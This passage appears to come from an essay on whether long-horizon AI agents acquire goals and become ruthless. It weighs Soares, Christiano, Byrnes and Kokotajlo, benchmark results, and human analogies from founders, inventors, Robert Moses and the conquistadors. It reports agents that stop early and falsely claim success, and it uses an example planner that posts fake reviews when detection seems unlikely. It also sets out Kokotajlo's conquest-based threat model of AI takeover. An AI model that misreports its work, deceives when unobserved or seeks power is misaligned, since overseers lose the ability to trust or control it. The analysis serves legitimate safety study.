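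Another commenter compared such a system to a short-sighted employee. The manager cares about a five-year plan and tells the employee each morning what to do that day. The employee deals with the problems that come up that day and then goes home. The company may reach its long-term goal even though the employee never cared about it. In an AI agent, the prompt and the harness can fill the manager's role.

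Training could follow the same pattern. To train an agent for six-month projects, developers could have a person review each hour of its work and score how promising the actions look for the project as a whole. The agent would then learn to do what will look promising to the reviewer, and might never acquire a goal about what happens in the sixth month. This would reduce performance, because reviewers can't reward a brilliant move if they don't recognise it. The commenter thought it unclear how large the loss would be.

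A defender of Soares answered that an agent that wants only what its prompt tells it to want would be very safe, but would still want something. Soares had claimed that long-horizon ability goes with wanting, not that the wanting must be hidden or uncontrollable. Christiano reasonably replied that if wanting includes pursuing whatever the prompt asks for, language models already wanted things in 2023, and it is hard to see what Soares meant by saying that they showed little sign of it. The defender answered that wanting comes in degrees and that these models had only a little.

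The two sides ended up closer than they had first appeared. Christiano agreed that more powerful systems were more likely to want things, especially systems that earn high reward in many different settings. He thought these might come to want the reward itself or something that reliably accompanies it. The commenter who made the employee comparison conceded that the comparison would fail if most of an agent's power came from large amounts of reinforcement learning, rather than from imitating people and following prompts that people wrote. This concession matters more now than it did in 2023 because developers now train agents on whole runs.

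They also had trouble finding a test. One sceptic gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that readers preferred, at least half the time, to a random novel from an American bookshop. The sceptic was 85% confident that, if this happened, systems "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it. Another participant objected that nearly the whole disagreement lay in the term "tool-like", which nobody knew how to measure.

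Experience with coding agents has since given the employee comparison some support. In early 2026 the podcaster Liron Shapira, who had long been pessimistic about AI, said that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had changed his mind a little. He had expected that even an AI told to make a cup of coffee would try to optimise the universe. Instead, the agent worked for a while and then stopped to wait for the next command. The agent lost nothing by stopping in these tasks, so this is only weak evidence of what an agent does when an instruction to stop conflicts with finishing.

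### Measuring persistence

If persistence helps make long tasks possible, it should be measurable separately from success at those tasks. Brown, Du Toit and colleagues tried to measure it this way in *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025). They hypothesised that persistence, dexterity and adaptability come before good independent performance on long tasks. They designed simple, program-generated tests of these abilities and compared agents' results with their scores on SWE-bench, where a model must fix a reported problem in a real software project.

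Scores on a simple adaptability test, based on a design from developmental psychology, correlated with SWE-bench scores at *r* = 0.95, which means they account for about 90% of the variation in a straight-line fit. Three other tests correlated above 0.8, so each accounts for more than 64%. One of the tests took about ten steps, yet its scores strongly predicted results on many others that took hundreds. Brown and colleagues also built a model that predicted SWE-bench scores correctly, but with large error bars, and they call the results preliminary.

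These correlations fit Soares's claim, but they would also appear if better models were simply better at everything. *PACE* (2026) points out that SWE-bench requires planning, code generation and verification, which cheaper, non-agentic tests already measure, so scores on those tests should predict agents' scores too. Separating persistence from general ability would require models that are equally capable but unequally persistent. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* also reports that precursor tests were not reliable enough to give early warning of scheming, meaning an AI's covert pursuit of goals its developers didn't intend. And Brown and colleagues measured whether agents *can* adapt and keep going when given a task, so an obedient employee might score very well on their tests.

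SWE-bench tasks are also fairly short. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tests agents on longer work. In each of its 69 tasks, an agent takes one program through 5 to 15 steps, each building on code the agent wrote earlier. Nine leading models attempted each task four times. They often passed individual steps but rarely completed a whole task. This may be partly because the chances of failure add up over many steps. An agent that passed 85% of steps would complete a 15-step task only 9% of the time. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) cites research in which accumulating errors hurt performance on long runs, even for agents that did well on short ones.

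But the failing agents in *Multi-step SWE* also behaved as Soares's argument would predict. They often stopped early and reported success, having checked their work only against their own expectations. An agent that does this is no longer working toward the outcome its user asked for, which is part of why it fails at the long task. So in late 2026, success at long tasks still seemed to be connected to keeping a steady target, and leading agents often fell short on both.

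### An AI that founds companies

Steven Byrnes argued for his prediction of a "ruthless sociopath" superintelligence in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, published in February 2026. He starts from something close to Soares's point. He asks us to imagine an AI that could found, grow and staff innovative companies for years without help. Almost any random sequence of actions would fail to do this, so there must be an explanation of how the AI finds the rare actions that work. Byrnes thinks there are only two possible explanations.

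Consequentialist planning means choosing actions by searching for those that lead to a desired result. Byrnes argues that this kind of planning is ruthless unless something restrains it, because the search will use any means that works. He thinks imitation learning, by contrast, gives us AI systems roughly as decent as the people they imitate.

Byrnes appeals to the experience of researchers who built planning and reinforcement learning systems before language models dominated the field. One such program paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. He says that these algorithms turn mild aims into alarming ones. For example, "it's good if the human is happy" becomes a search for whatever makes happiness most probable, such as drugging the human by force. Similarly, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

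Byrnes considers founders consequentialist planners too, so he has to explain why most of them, like most people, are not ruthless sociopaths. He credits social instincts, which evolved as part of the brain's built-in reward system and make kindness, friendship and other people's approval feel good in themselves.

*Foom & Doom 2* illustrates the difference with a man called Ahmed, who is queuing for ice cream. An observer with no social instincts learns facts from this, such as that people who queue here get ice cream after a few minutes, and joins the queue only if they already like ice cream. Most people also react to Ahmed himself. They feel sorry for him if he looks sad, or want to join in because they admire him. Byrnes thinks we are so used to this reaction that we mistake it for part of intelligence.

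When a commenter suggested that people behave decently mostly because of incentives, Byrnes offered another example. Alice, a retired hospice nurse, is alone in a snowbound house with her dying daughter Beth, and nobody will ever know what she does. Byrnes predicted that over 90% of people in Alice's position would comfort Beth. The commenter agreed but pointed out that the feeling between parents and children is unusually strong, and that there has been a lot of casual cruelty in history. That objection seems fair, because the example shows that people can care about someone without an outside incentive, but not that such care would restrain a founder dealing with strangers.

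Byrnes treats company founders as evidence of how much planning can accomplish, but he doesn't treat their scruples as evidence about AI, because he thinks those scruples come from something that AI developers would have to add separately. If he is right about where scruples come from, the existence of many decent entrepreneurs doesn't refute his argument.

A commenter suggested a different origin for those scruples. People are good at reading one another, so someone who only pretended to care about friends would eventually lose them. Actually caring may have been the best way to seem caring, in which case similar pressure on AI systems might make them care too. Byrnes replied that pretending is not hard, since people can talk about a television character and then the actor without getting confused. He thinks that most people find lying tiring for emotional reasons, and that a superintelligence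 would work out what its overseers were looking for. The disagreement depends on whether people get better at inspecting AI systems as fast as the systems get better at pretending, and neither of them could show whether that will happen.

### The sealed box

Byrnes doesn't think we can avoid ruthless AI by sticking with language models, which imitate people, because he doesn't think imitation can produce superintelligence. He asks us to imagine millions of language models sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans have passed a similar test, since they developed farming, algebra and electricity without being given training data about them.

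Byrnes says that models in the box would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, they would keep some mistakes and build on them until the whole body of knowledge became nonsense. If they kept what worked, they would be selecting ideas by their consequences, and over the centuries more of their knowledge would come from this selection and less from the human writing they began with. Byrnes concludes that language models will either never reach superintelligence or reach it by becoming consequentialist planners. He expects ruthlessness either way, because if language models never get there, some other kind of AI will.

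He doubts that models could simply imitate how people learn, because they are good at imitating Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying category theory (a branch of abstract mathematics), but not the learning that happened in between. He also doubts that very good notes could replace learning, and explains why with a thought experiment. A long line of capable adults who have never encountered linear algebra must invent it together, and each gets one hour before handing over their notes. He thinks they would fail however many of them there were, because it takes more than an hour to absorb the ideas already in the notes.

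This is a good argument that progress without a teacher needs some test of what works, but it gives weaker support to the claim that such progress leads to ruthlessness. One commenter proposed that developers could keep training the models' character throughout, and that the models could judge new ideas partly by the values they already had, as people do. If each round of learning replaces 1% of what shapes a model's behaviour, and all of the replacement comes from selection for results, the original human influence falls to 37% after a hundred rounds and below 1% after five hundred. But if a fifth of each replacement comes from character training, the share that comes from human values settles at 20%. It is unknown whether 20% would be enough, but the dilution Byrnes describes is not inevitable.

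### Are there only two explanations?

Several commenters asked how Byrnes knew that planning and imitation were the only possibilities. He acknowledged that ordinary hand-written programs also do impressive things, though he doubted they could reach superintelligence. He also argued that if another promising method existed, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. This is decent evidence that no other method will succeed in the next few years, but weak evidence that none is possible.

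Organisations are a harder case for Byrnes. The 2023 commenters noted that corporations reach long-term goals although few of the people inside them care about those goals. A company staffed by AI agents might do the same if each agent had a one-hour assignment and people approved each stage. Byrnes could reply that the company as a whole is then doing the planning. That seems right, but whether such a company behaved ruthlessly would then depend less on the character of any one agent than on what its managers approved and how much they could see.

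Developers can also combine planning with imitation, as they already do when training current agents. One commenter thought it more likely than not that such training could produce something like a very good scientist or entrepreneur, who plans hard but has good enough principles to avoid dangerous projects or be careful with them. Byrnes mainly objected that this character would not survive unlimited learning without human input, which is a much narrower claim than saying that planning makes an agent ruthless.

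He had accepted the mixture in principle before. In a review of Soares's post, he wrote that an AI could want both to achieve a long-term goal and to act with integrity, as people can, and that it might choose integrity when the two conflicted. He also thinks that a way to build a powerful planner that isn't ruthless "probably exists", and he is looking for it in his own research, but he says nobody knows how to do it yet.

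Ruthlessness may come from planning toward an aim that leaves out something that matters. Suppose an agent is promoting a restaurant. An honest campaign is worth 50 to the business and fake reviews are worth 80, but the developers think the deception does 60 worth of harm. If the agent's aim subtracts 60 whenever it posts fake reviews, they are worth only 20, so it runs the honest campaign. If training instead taught it to subtract 60 only when it gets caught, and it expects to be caught one time in ten, the expected penalty is 6. The fake reviews are then worth 74, so it posts them. The agent plans the same way in both cases, but in the second its aim penalizes getting caught rather than the deception itself.

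But better planning makes the faulty aim more dangerous. Fake reviews beat the honest campaign whenever the chance of getting caught is below one half. An excellent planner would probably find a way to keep the chance that low, while a mediocre one might never do so. Planning isn't ruthless by itself, but developers who build stronger planners need to specify aims more carefully, and Byrnes is pessimistic mostly because he doubts they can.

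A commenter on his post raised the further difficulty that a planner can't compare outcomes with the world directly, so it has to use its own learned ideas of them. This is encouraging in that its aim might include something like loyalty or keeping promises, but a long enough search may also find plans that match the planner's *idea* of loyalty very well without being loyal. The commenter added that planners need to avoid fooling themselves this way to be competent at all, so research that makes them more capable might also make such aims more dependable.

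How far ahead the agent looks also matters. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* pointed out that preferences can be about consequences without being only about the distant future, since people who plan sensibly still spend money on a day out. If a planner values the present, sacrificing it to build power for later has a downside.

### What the mathematics of 2026 shows about imitation

Byrnes bases his prediction about language models on his view that they get nearly all their ability from imitation. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he puts the share at 99% and supports that figure with a partly invented example in which a model has to prove something difficult. The table gives the chance of a correct proof after each stage of training.

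| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| None (random settings) | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| Imitation of human text | 0.1% |
| Reward for answers that raters prefer | 1% |
| Reward for answers that a checker accepts | 30% |

Imitation raises the chance by 47 powers of ten, and the two later stages together raise it by about two and a half. By this measure, imitation accounts for 95% of the improvement, which is close to Byrnes's figure. But most of those 47 powers of ten come from writing readable mathematics instead of random characters. A student who learned to read and write proofs from textbooks would get a similar score for imitation and might still be a determined planner. The measure is even less informative about character, because if a model can reach its goal either honestly or by cheating, a small amount of training may decide which it does. Byrnes suspects that the last stage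 has made models lie and cheat more.

The example was out of date within months. In July 2025 Willison (2025) quoted the mathematician Daniel Litt, who thought it was obvious that AI was not clearly close to proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He said that research takes months or years, whereas contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad average an hour and a half per problem. He listed long-term planning and consistency among the likely obstacles. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that in February 2026, the month of Byrnes's post, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their models solve ten research-level questions.

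By August, an OpenAI model called Astra had solved ten major open problems. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) listed results in fields from high-dimensional geometry to quantum complexity, and reported that an unreleased version of Claude had greatly improved on decades-old work on the Riemann hypothesis. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

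These models can't have copied people's solutions, because nobody had solved the problems. They may still have imitated people's methods, combining known techniques in ways no one had tried. Mowshowitz's earlier post, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, gives this reading some support. When people gave other models the same problems, even without hints, the results revealed what he called a "mathematical proofs overhang", meaning that existing models could already prove things nobody had asked them to prove. But developers had also trained those models by reward, so we can't tell from the overhang which stage of training produced the ability.

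The results also fit the view that reward and search now contribute much more than Byrnes allowed. Mathematics suits both unusually well because a computer can check a proof. Developers can reward a model for proofs that pass, and a model working on a problem can try one approach after another until something passes. That is consequentialist planning in the plain sense of searching for whatever gives the desired result. If such planning explains the results, language models have moved some way toward the kind of AI that Byrnes fears, while still building on human training data.

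Byrnes can also say that his actual claim still holds. He told Liron Shapira that he shouldn't have predicted that language models would "plateau", since chess programs also keep improving at chess. He meant that they would never match people in certain respects, above all in building up new fields with no human help. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, made a similar distinction in August when he said that Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics", a remark quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. Solving a problem that someone else has posed is different from inventing linear algebra. But Byrnes had also said that models struggle more the further they get from what people have already worked out, and the proofs of 2026 show that they can now get a long way beyond it.

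The evidence from mathematics supports Christiano's picture of wanting. A system that tries hundreds of approaches to one conjecture wants the proof in the behavioural sense, and it wants it because somebody gave it the conjecture. But proving theorems gives a system very little opportunity to be ruthless, since there are no customers to deceive or rivals to ruin, and a proof checker prevents most cheating. Founding a company has none of these protections, so a model's good conduct while proving theorems is poor evidence of how it would behave in business.

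Byrnes has said what would count against his view. He would definitely be confused if a model trained by reward alone, with no human text, turned out not to be psychopathic. He would probably be confused if a model was still decent after so much reward training that its written reasoning was no longer in any recognisable language. He might be confused if reward-trained models produced results that the same models would have been astronomically unlikely to produce before that training, however cleverly their answers were sampled. The 2026 proofs could be such results, but finding out would require testing the models as they were before reward training, which their developers are best placed to do. In June 2026, Byrnes still held that there are good reasons to expect a ruthless superintelligence unless someone invents a way to prevent it (Byrnes, 2026, *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious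 misalignment debate*).

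## How do ambitious people actually pursue their goals?

Economists and psychologists have studied founders and inventors for decades, and their findings only partly match the picture of a driven person as someone who fixes on a goal, pushes past every obstacle and gathers whatever power the goal requires. People who reason from founders or conquerors to AI agents usually assume that this picture is accurate.

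### Goals that form along the way

Saras Sarasvathy, an entrepreneurship researcher, studied how very successful founders think. In an interview with the University of Virginia, she says she counted people as experts if they had spent at least ten years founding and running companies, had started more than one, had both succeeded and failed, and had taken at least one company public. Only 245 people in the world qualified, and 45 agreed to take part. Each worked through 17 pages of typical business problems while thinking aloud. *What Makes Entrepreneurs Entrepreneurial?* (Sarasvathy, 2005) describes 30 founders whose companies were worth between $200 million and $6.5 billion.

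*Effectual versus predictive logics in entrepreneurial decision-making* (Dew, Read and colleagues, 2009) used the same method to compare 27 expert founders with 37 MBA students. Everyone had to find a market for an imaginary product, a game about starting a business. The founders as a group thought of 28 different markets, and the students thought of 12. When the researchers supplied market research, 15 of the founders said they didn't believe the numbers, compared with 2 of the students. Twenty-four of the founders worried aloud about money, but fewer than half of the students did. More than half of the founders and about a tenth of the students talked about bringing in partners. One founder proposed skipping the research and trying to sell the game immediately, "Even before I have the machine."

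Dew and colleagues compare the students to a cook who picks a recipe and then shops for it, and the founders to a cook who looks at the ingredients in the kitchen and imagines what they could make. Sarasvathy calls the founders' approach "effectuation". Founders who work this way start from what they have, what they know and whom they know, and their goal takes shape as other people join.

This complicates Soares's picture of a founder who keeps finding new ways to open her bakery. If the landlord sells the building, an expert founder might start supplying bread to restaurants because a friend has a spare kitchen. By the behavioural definition of wanting, she never wanted the bakery very much, since different starting points would have led her to different businesses. She may still want to build some successful company, and she could be as persistent as anyone in pursuing that, so we learn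 little from calling someone persistent unless we know which goal stays fixed while they adapt. The founders in the study had started seven ventures each on average, so they were evidently willing to begin again.

The findings also don't fully support the idea that founders gather as many resources as they can. The experts mostly considered how much they could afford to lose, rather than looking for the largest expected return and then raising the money to pursue it, as a textbook would recommend. They did gather partners, but under effectuation partners help decide what the company will do, based on their own wishes. Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to protect its final goal from change. A founder who gives up one product in return for a partner's help is either treating that product as an instrumental goal or never cared much about it.

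A serious gap in this evidence is that Dew and colleagues left surprises out of the exercise to keep the sessions short, so they couldn't observe how the founders would have responded to a setback. The students were also much younger than the founders, and their business school courses had trained them to plan from goals, which may explain some of the contrast. Founders probably don't start from the means they have forever, either. Perry (2012) reports Sarasvathy's argument that they rely on this approach most in the early, uncertain stage and move toward planning from goals once the market becomes more predictable. Finally, everyone in the expert group had succeeded, so the study can't rule out that founders who went bankrupt also started from the means they had.

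### Inventors who were told to stop

*Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* (Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza, 2007) studied independent inventors who had asked experts to assess their ideas. Of those advised to stop, 29% kept spending money on the project and 51% kept spending time on it. According to *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship* (Åstebro, Herz and colleagues, 2014), the sample consisted of 820 Canadians who had paid for the assessment, and their further efforts produced little or nothing of value.

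Inventors were more likely to carry on if they were optimists, meaning they generally believed that good things would happen, or if they had already put in more money. After being advised to quit, optimists spent 166% more than pessimists. Someone who had already spent $10,000 typically went on to spend another $10,000. Time spent seems to have a similar effect. In *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, Adomdza (2004) found that the longer people had worked on an invention, the more they discounted the advice.

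Omohundro's rational agent wouldn't treat money already spent as a reason to spend more, because that money is gone whatever happens next. The inventors persisted at least partly because they misjudged their prospects, and their persistence used up resources instead of gathering them. So we can't infer from a person's refusal to give up that they have calculated that persistence will serve their goal. People who persist because they are hopeful or have spent their savings on a prototype give little support to the argument that an AI agent would persist because it plans well.

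### The founders we never hear about

Some inventors do profit from ignoring advice, and they are the ones people write books about. *The Return to Independent Invention* (Åstebro, 2003) traced 1,091 inventions and found that only 75 reached the market. Of those, 60% lost money and six returned more than 1,400%. A journalist writing about inventors would naturally interview those six, and most of them could probably describe a moment when a sensible person would have given up.

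Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from the cases that lasted or succeeded while overlooking the ones that didn't. Suppose 500 founders never give up and another 500 quit at the first bad news. A win is worth 30 times a founder's savings. The founders who never give up have a 2% chance of winning and otherwise lose all their savings. The founders who quit have a 0.2% chance of winning and otherwise lose a tenth of theirs.

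Of the roughly eleven winners, ten will be stubborn. Refusing to quit makes winning ten times more likely in this example, but it is still a bad bet because the average stubborn founder loses 38% of their savings, while the average quitter loses 4%. Anyone who studies only the winners will miss these losses and conclude that stubbornness is the key to success.

Many entrepreneurs are sure they will succeed, though most new companies fail. Åstebro and colleagues report that of 510,654 businesses founded in the United States in 1996, more than half had failed within six years. Only 175, or about 0.03%, had reached annual sales above $100 million. Startups backed by venture capital have better odds, but their founders' shares still ended up worthless in almost three-quarters of cases. Yet in one survey of 3,000 entrepreneurs, a third rated their own chance of success at ten out of ten.

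AI agents could acquire this bias too, because language models learn about founders from what people have written, and people write far more about the ones who succeeded. Rewarding agents for finished tasks may reinforce it. Unlike the Canadian inventors, who bore the losses from their failed persistence, an agent loses nothing by persisting and failing unless its developers add a penalty.

### How much does persistence predict?

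Measuring persistence in many people, whether or not they succeed, is a fairer way to find out what it does. Psychologists have done this in studies of "grit", a term Angela Duckworth popularised for perseverance and commitment to long-term goals. *Much ado about grit* (Credé, Tynan and Harms, 2017) combined results from 88 samples containing 66,807 people and found that grit was only moderately correlated with how well people performed and whether they stayed in a programme. Its estimate for academic performance, quoted in *Does grit protect against the adverse effects of depression on academic achievement?*, was *r* = 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in performance between people.

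The most famous evidence for grit came from cadets at West Point, the American military academy. One paper reported that cadets with above-average grit were 99% more likely than average cadets to finish basic training. When Credé reanalysed the data, the increase was closer to 3%, according to Iowa State University (2016). Both figures can describe the same cadets, because doubling the odds of finishing can raise the probability only slightly. If 95 out of 100 average cadets finish, the odds are 19 to 1, and doubling them to 38 to 1 raises the number who finish to about 97.

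Grit predicts success better in some settings. *Putting the Goal Back into Grit* cites a study in which grit predicted completion of a very intensive training programme better than cognitive or physical ability did. *Entrepreneurs can create a better tomorrow*, a survey of 1,398 German entrepreneurs, says that researchers have repeatedly linked grit to better performance by new companies. Entrepreneurs are the group we care about most here, though surveys of them tend to miss people whose companies have already closed. *Grit (effortful persistence) can be measured with a short scale* reports that, in a broad sample of working Germans, grit was associated with income and job prestige only about a third as strongly as cognitive ability was, but was more strongly associated with working overtime.

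Credé, Tynan and Harms also found that grit was very strongly correlated with conscientiousness, the personality trait of being orderly, hard-working, self-controlled and reliable. *Beyond standardized measures* reports that, in their analysis, overall grit explained essentially nothing more about academic performance once they accounted for conscientiousness. Perseverance, measured separately from steady interests, still explained some of the difference.

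For the comparison with AI agents, persistence's link to conscientiousness may matter more than its weak link to success. Across the population, persistent people seem to be more self-controlled and reliable. Cate Hall guessed that very "agentic" people often have few scruples, and this may be true of a conspicuous few. But the argument that a persistent agent will disregard rules because persistent people do is based on those few rather than on typical persistent people.

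### Lower pay and more control

Some people keep running their own businesses even though they would probably earn more as employees. In *Does entrepreneurship pay?*, Hamilton (2000) compared the earnings of self-employed Americans with those of employees. He estimated that after ten years in business, median earnings were 35% lower than in employment. He found that the gap wasn't due to less able workers choosing self-employment, and it would probably have been larger if he had counted employees' benefits.

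Tax records suggest that self-employment pays better. Bhandari, Kass and colleagues (2024), in *On the Nature of Entrepreneurship*, used American data from 2000 to 2015 and estimated that, by the age of 55, people who had tried self-employment earned an average of $134,000 a year, while similar people who had stayed in jobs earned $79,000. They criticise earlier work for focusing on the typical self-employed person rather than the typical dollar earned in self-employment. Their data still fit a version of Hamilton's finding, because about 57% of the long-term self-employed earned less than comparable employees and together received only 16% of the group's income.

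Many people seem to accept lower pay for years to run their own business. Hamilton thought they were getting something other than money from it, and Åstebro and colleagues consider control a likely candidate. They describe an experiment in which 108 students, who could bet on either their own answer to a question or a partner's, gave up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings to keep control of the result. In another experiment, participants valued making a decision themselves 16.7% more than an equivalent gamble that followed from somebody else's decision. These were students in laboratories, so the numbers may not apply to people with larger financial commitments.

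If people enjoy control, a founder may cling to it for that reason and not because she has concluded that it will help the company. That weakens the argument from founders to AI agents, since software may not enjoy control. The kind of control people want also matters. The students wanted their own decisions to count, which is very different from wanting to rule others. Åstebro and colleagues cite surveys in which most small businesses began small and stayed small, and their owners did not intend to grow them. A plumber who values being her own boss may be very persistent without wanting to run a large company.

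### Robert Moses and the bridges

Some people start out wanting control of their work and come to want control of a city. *The Power Broker* (1974), by the journalist Robert Caro, describes how Robert Moses dominated the building of New York's parks, bridges and expressways for about forty years without ever winning an election.

Moses began as a reformer. In the 1910s he designed a system for grading New York's city employees on merit, so that jobs and raises would no longer depend on political favours. He worked on it obsessively and would not compromise, and the politicians who relied on those favours defeated it. At about thirty he was out of work. Caro believes Moses learned from this defeat that good ideas achieve nothing without power. He then joined the circle of Al Smith, the governor of New York, and became an expert at drafting laws. In 1924 he wrote the law that created a park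 commission for Long Island, which he went on to run. The law gave the commission sweeping powers to seize land, in language few legislators had understood. Moses used these powers to build parkways and the enormous public beach at Jones Beach.

Moses had been just as stubborn about the grading system as he later was about the beach, but by then he had a patron and knew the law. Nobody would have written a biography about his persistence if he had stayed unemployed.

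Robert Moses's most lasting source of power was the Triborough Bridge Authority, a public body that was supposed to repay its debts out of tolls and then dissolve. In the late 1930s he had the law changed so that the authority could keep borrowing for new projects. He also wrote its powers into its contracts with bondholders. The US Constitution restricts states from interfering with contracts, so mayors and governors could no longer easily take those powers back. The tolls gave him a budget that no elected official controlled, and he used construction contracts, legal fees and insurance business to win the loyalty of unions, banks and politicians. He wasn't trying to get rich, and he took no salary for many of his posts.

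Up to this point, Moses behaves much as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. He wanted to build parks and roads, and he gathered money, allies and protection against dismissal because these helped him build more. Caro argues that power then gradually became a final goal. His evidence includes the Cross Bronx Expressway. In the 1950s, residents of East Tremont proposed moving one mile of the route by about two blocks, which would have saved roughly 1,500 apartments. Moses refused, although the alternative seems to have been practical. If he had wanted power only to build roads, he should have accepted an equally good road that made fewer enemies.

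Moses may have had other reasons for refusing to change the route. A change would have taken time, and giving way to one neighbourhood might have encouraged all the others along the route to resist. A reputation for never backing down would also have been useful in later fights. Moses rejected Caro's book, and later historians such as Kenneth Jackson have judged his public works more kindly. Even after Caro's hundreds of interviews and more than a thousand pages, it is hard to be sure whether Moses liked power or just kept needing it. It will be at least as hard to tell from behaviour alone whether training has taught AI systems to value power for its own sake.

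Moses kept his power for decades. He repeatedly got his way by threatening to resign, until Governor Nelson Rockefeller accepted a resignation in 1962. In 1968 Rockefeller merged Triborough into a larger transport agency. The bondholders could have fought the merger in court, but the governor's brother ran the bank that represented them.

### Three conquerors

Moses started with a governor's support. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) considers people who started with much less relative to what they took. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the essay for AI Impacts, a research group. He thought the European conquests of the early 1500s showed that an AI that began in a single laboratory could take over the world without first becoming stronger than everyone else combined. The common view he was answering held that it would need that much strength first, perhaps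 by inventing some godlike technology.

| Commander | Force at the start | What he took | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–1521 | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons | The Aztec empire, with several million people | Peoples who resented Aztec rule; smallpox from 1520 |
| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 soldiers | The Inca empire, which was larger still, though fighting went on until 1572 | A civil war, an epidemic and local allies |
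| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 men | Ports from which Portugal could control trade in the Indian Ocean | Local allies, better ships and reinforcements from home |

Cortés had no permission for his expedition. He destroyed his own ships so that his men couldn't retreat, marched to the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, and took the emperor hostage. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. The Aztecs then rose against the Spaniards, who fought their way out of the city with heavy losses and came back the next year with a huge army of local allies. Pizarro told the Inca emperor that he came in peace, ambushed him at their meeting and ruled through him for months before killing him.

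Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly, even if it starts with a tiny share of the world's resources, knows little about the place it is invading and has constant infighting. It needs better technology and more cunning than its opponents, but the advantage doesn't have to be huge. For AI, he pictures a faction of people with AI advisers defeating a faction without them, and the advisers ending up in charge.

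Little of this depends on the conquerors' personal drive. Kokotajlo thinks it very unlikely that one small region produced three commanders of exceptional talent within a few years. He also doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. He attributes the Europeans' success to better technology combined with more experience of this kind of venture. The Portuguese had been seizing ports along the African coast for generations, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. The essay is better evidence of how much a modest advantage can achieve than of how ambition affects people.

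### Disease, allies, luck and selection

Kokotajlo's treatment of disease drew the most criticism. Matthew Barnett and others replied that smallpox and other Old World diseases had wrecked the American empires and European cunning had little to do with it. Part of Kokotajlo's response was to suppose that a small force with better weapons and more experience can normally defeat an opponent 10,000 times its size. If an epidemic had removed 90% of the opponent's strength, the force would still have beaten the equivalent of an opponent 1,000 times its size, which is almost as alarming.

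The critics argued that a society that loses 90% of its people may keep far less than 10% of its strength, because when most officials, farmers and officers are dead or sick, orders stop arriving and food runs out. This is the main point in dispute, and population figures alone can't settle it. The order of events can help a little. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, after Cortés had already captured the emperor and governed through him for months. But he lost the city that summer and retook it only after the epidemic had struck. Kokotajlo added a caveat limiting his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption. He withdrew it after reading three long histories, and says his original claims were correct.

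He also points out that plague played no part in Afonso's success. That is true, but Afonso was taking ports and did not overthrow the surrounding empires. The only conqueror who had no help from an epidemic also took the least territory, which is roughly what the critics would expect.

Another doubt is whether these forces were small, given their local allies. At the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so Spaniards made up around 1% of his army. One could call this a revolt by the Aztecs' subjects and enemies, with Spanish help. Kokotajlo accepts these facts and includes them in his theory. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave later in 2020, he calls military takeover "a diplomatic process" of persuading people to obey. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, so a conqueror can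 begin with a small force. The allies had plans of their own, but the Spanish later broke their treaties with them and took control of the whole region.

Some historians would add that this control was limited for a long time, because the Spanish ruled through local nobles and existing systems of tribute. Kokotajlo responds that the important moment is when the conquered lose any realistic chance to drive the invaders out, even if the worst consequences come decades later. The Maya kept that chance for much longer, and their last independent kingdom held out until 1697. The conquistadors' methods worked best where power was already concentrated in one person, and the Maya had no single emperor to kidnap.

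Luck clearly played some part, since by Kokotajlo's own account the Spaniards were nearly wiped out several times. He thinks luck can't be the main explanation, because three such conquests in one generation, all by people from the same corner of Europe, would be too great a coincidence. But the three aren't independent. If Pizarro won by copying Cortés, two of the successes come from one discovery, so the coincidence is smaller than it looks, though luck still doesn't fully explain the conquests.

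Kokotajlo anticipated the complaint that he had picked his cases to suit his argument. He says he had never heard of Afonso when he began writing. He predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that similar conquests must have happened around the same time, then looked for one and found it. He adds that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so there were no comparable empires for other conquistadors to have failed against. When somebody at his talk asked about failed expeditions, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. Cortés and Pizarro both nearly ended the same way.

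On that guess, two of eight to fourteen expeditions brought down an empire. Survivorship bias would ruin a claim that small, determined groups usually win, but it does much less damage to the claim that they sometimes can, because one real case is enough to prove that. Kokotajlo says "occasionally", and his essay works well as a warning. It doesn't help estimate how often an ambitious agent would succeed, which Carlsmith's calculation about going rogue requires.

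### Which parts of ambition go together?

Moses, Cortés and Pizarro each had all five parts of relentless ambition. Less famous people can easily have some parts without the others. The Canadian inventors were very persistent and were running through their savings. Most small business owners work for their own reasons and never want a second shop. Sarasvathy's experts built very large companies while taking care not to risk more than they could afford to lose.

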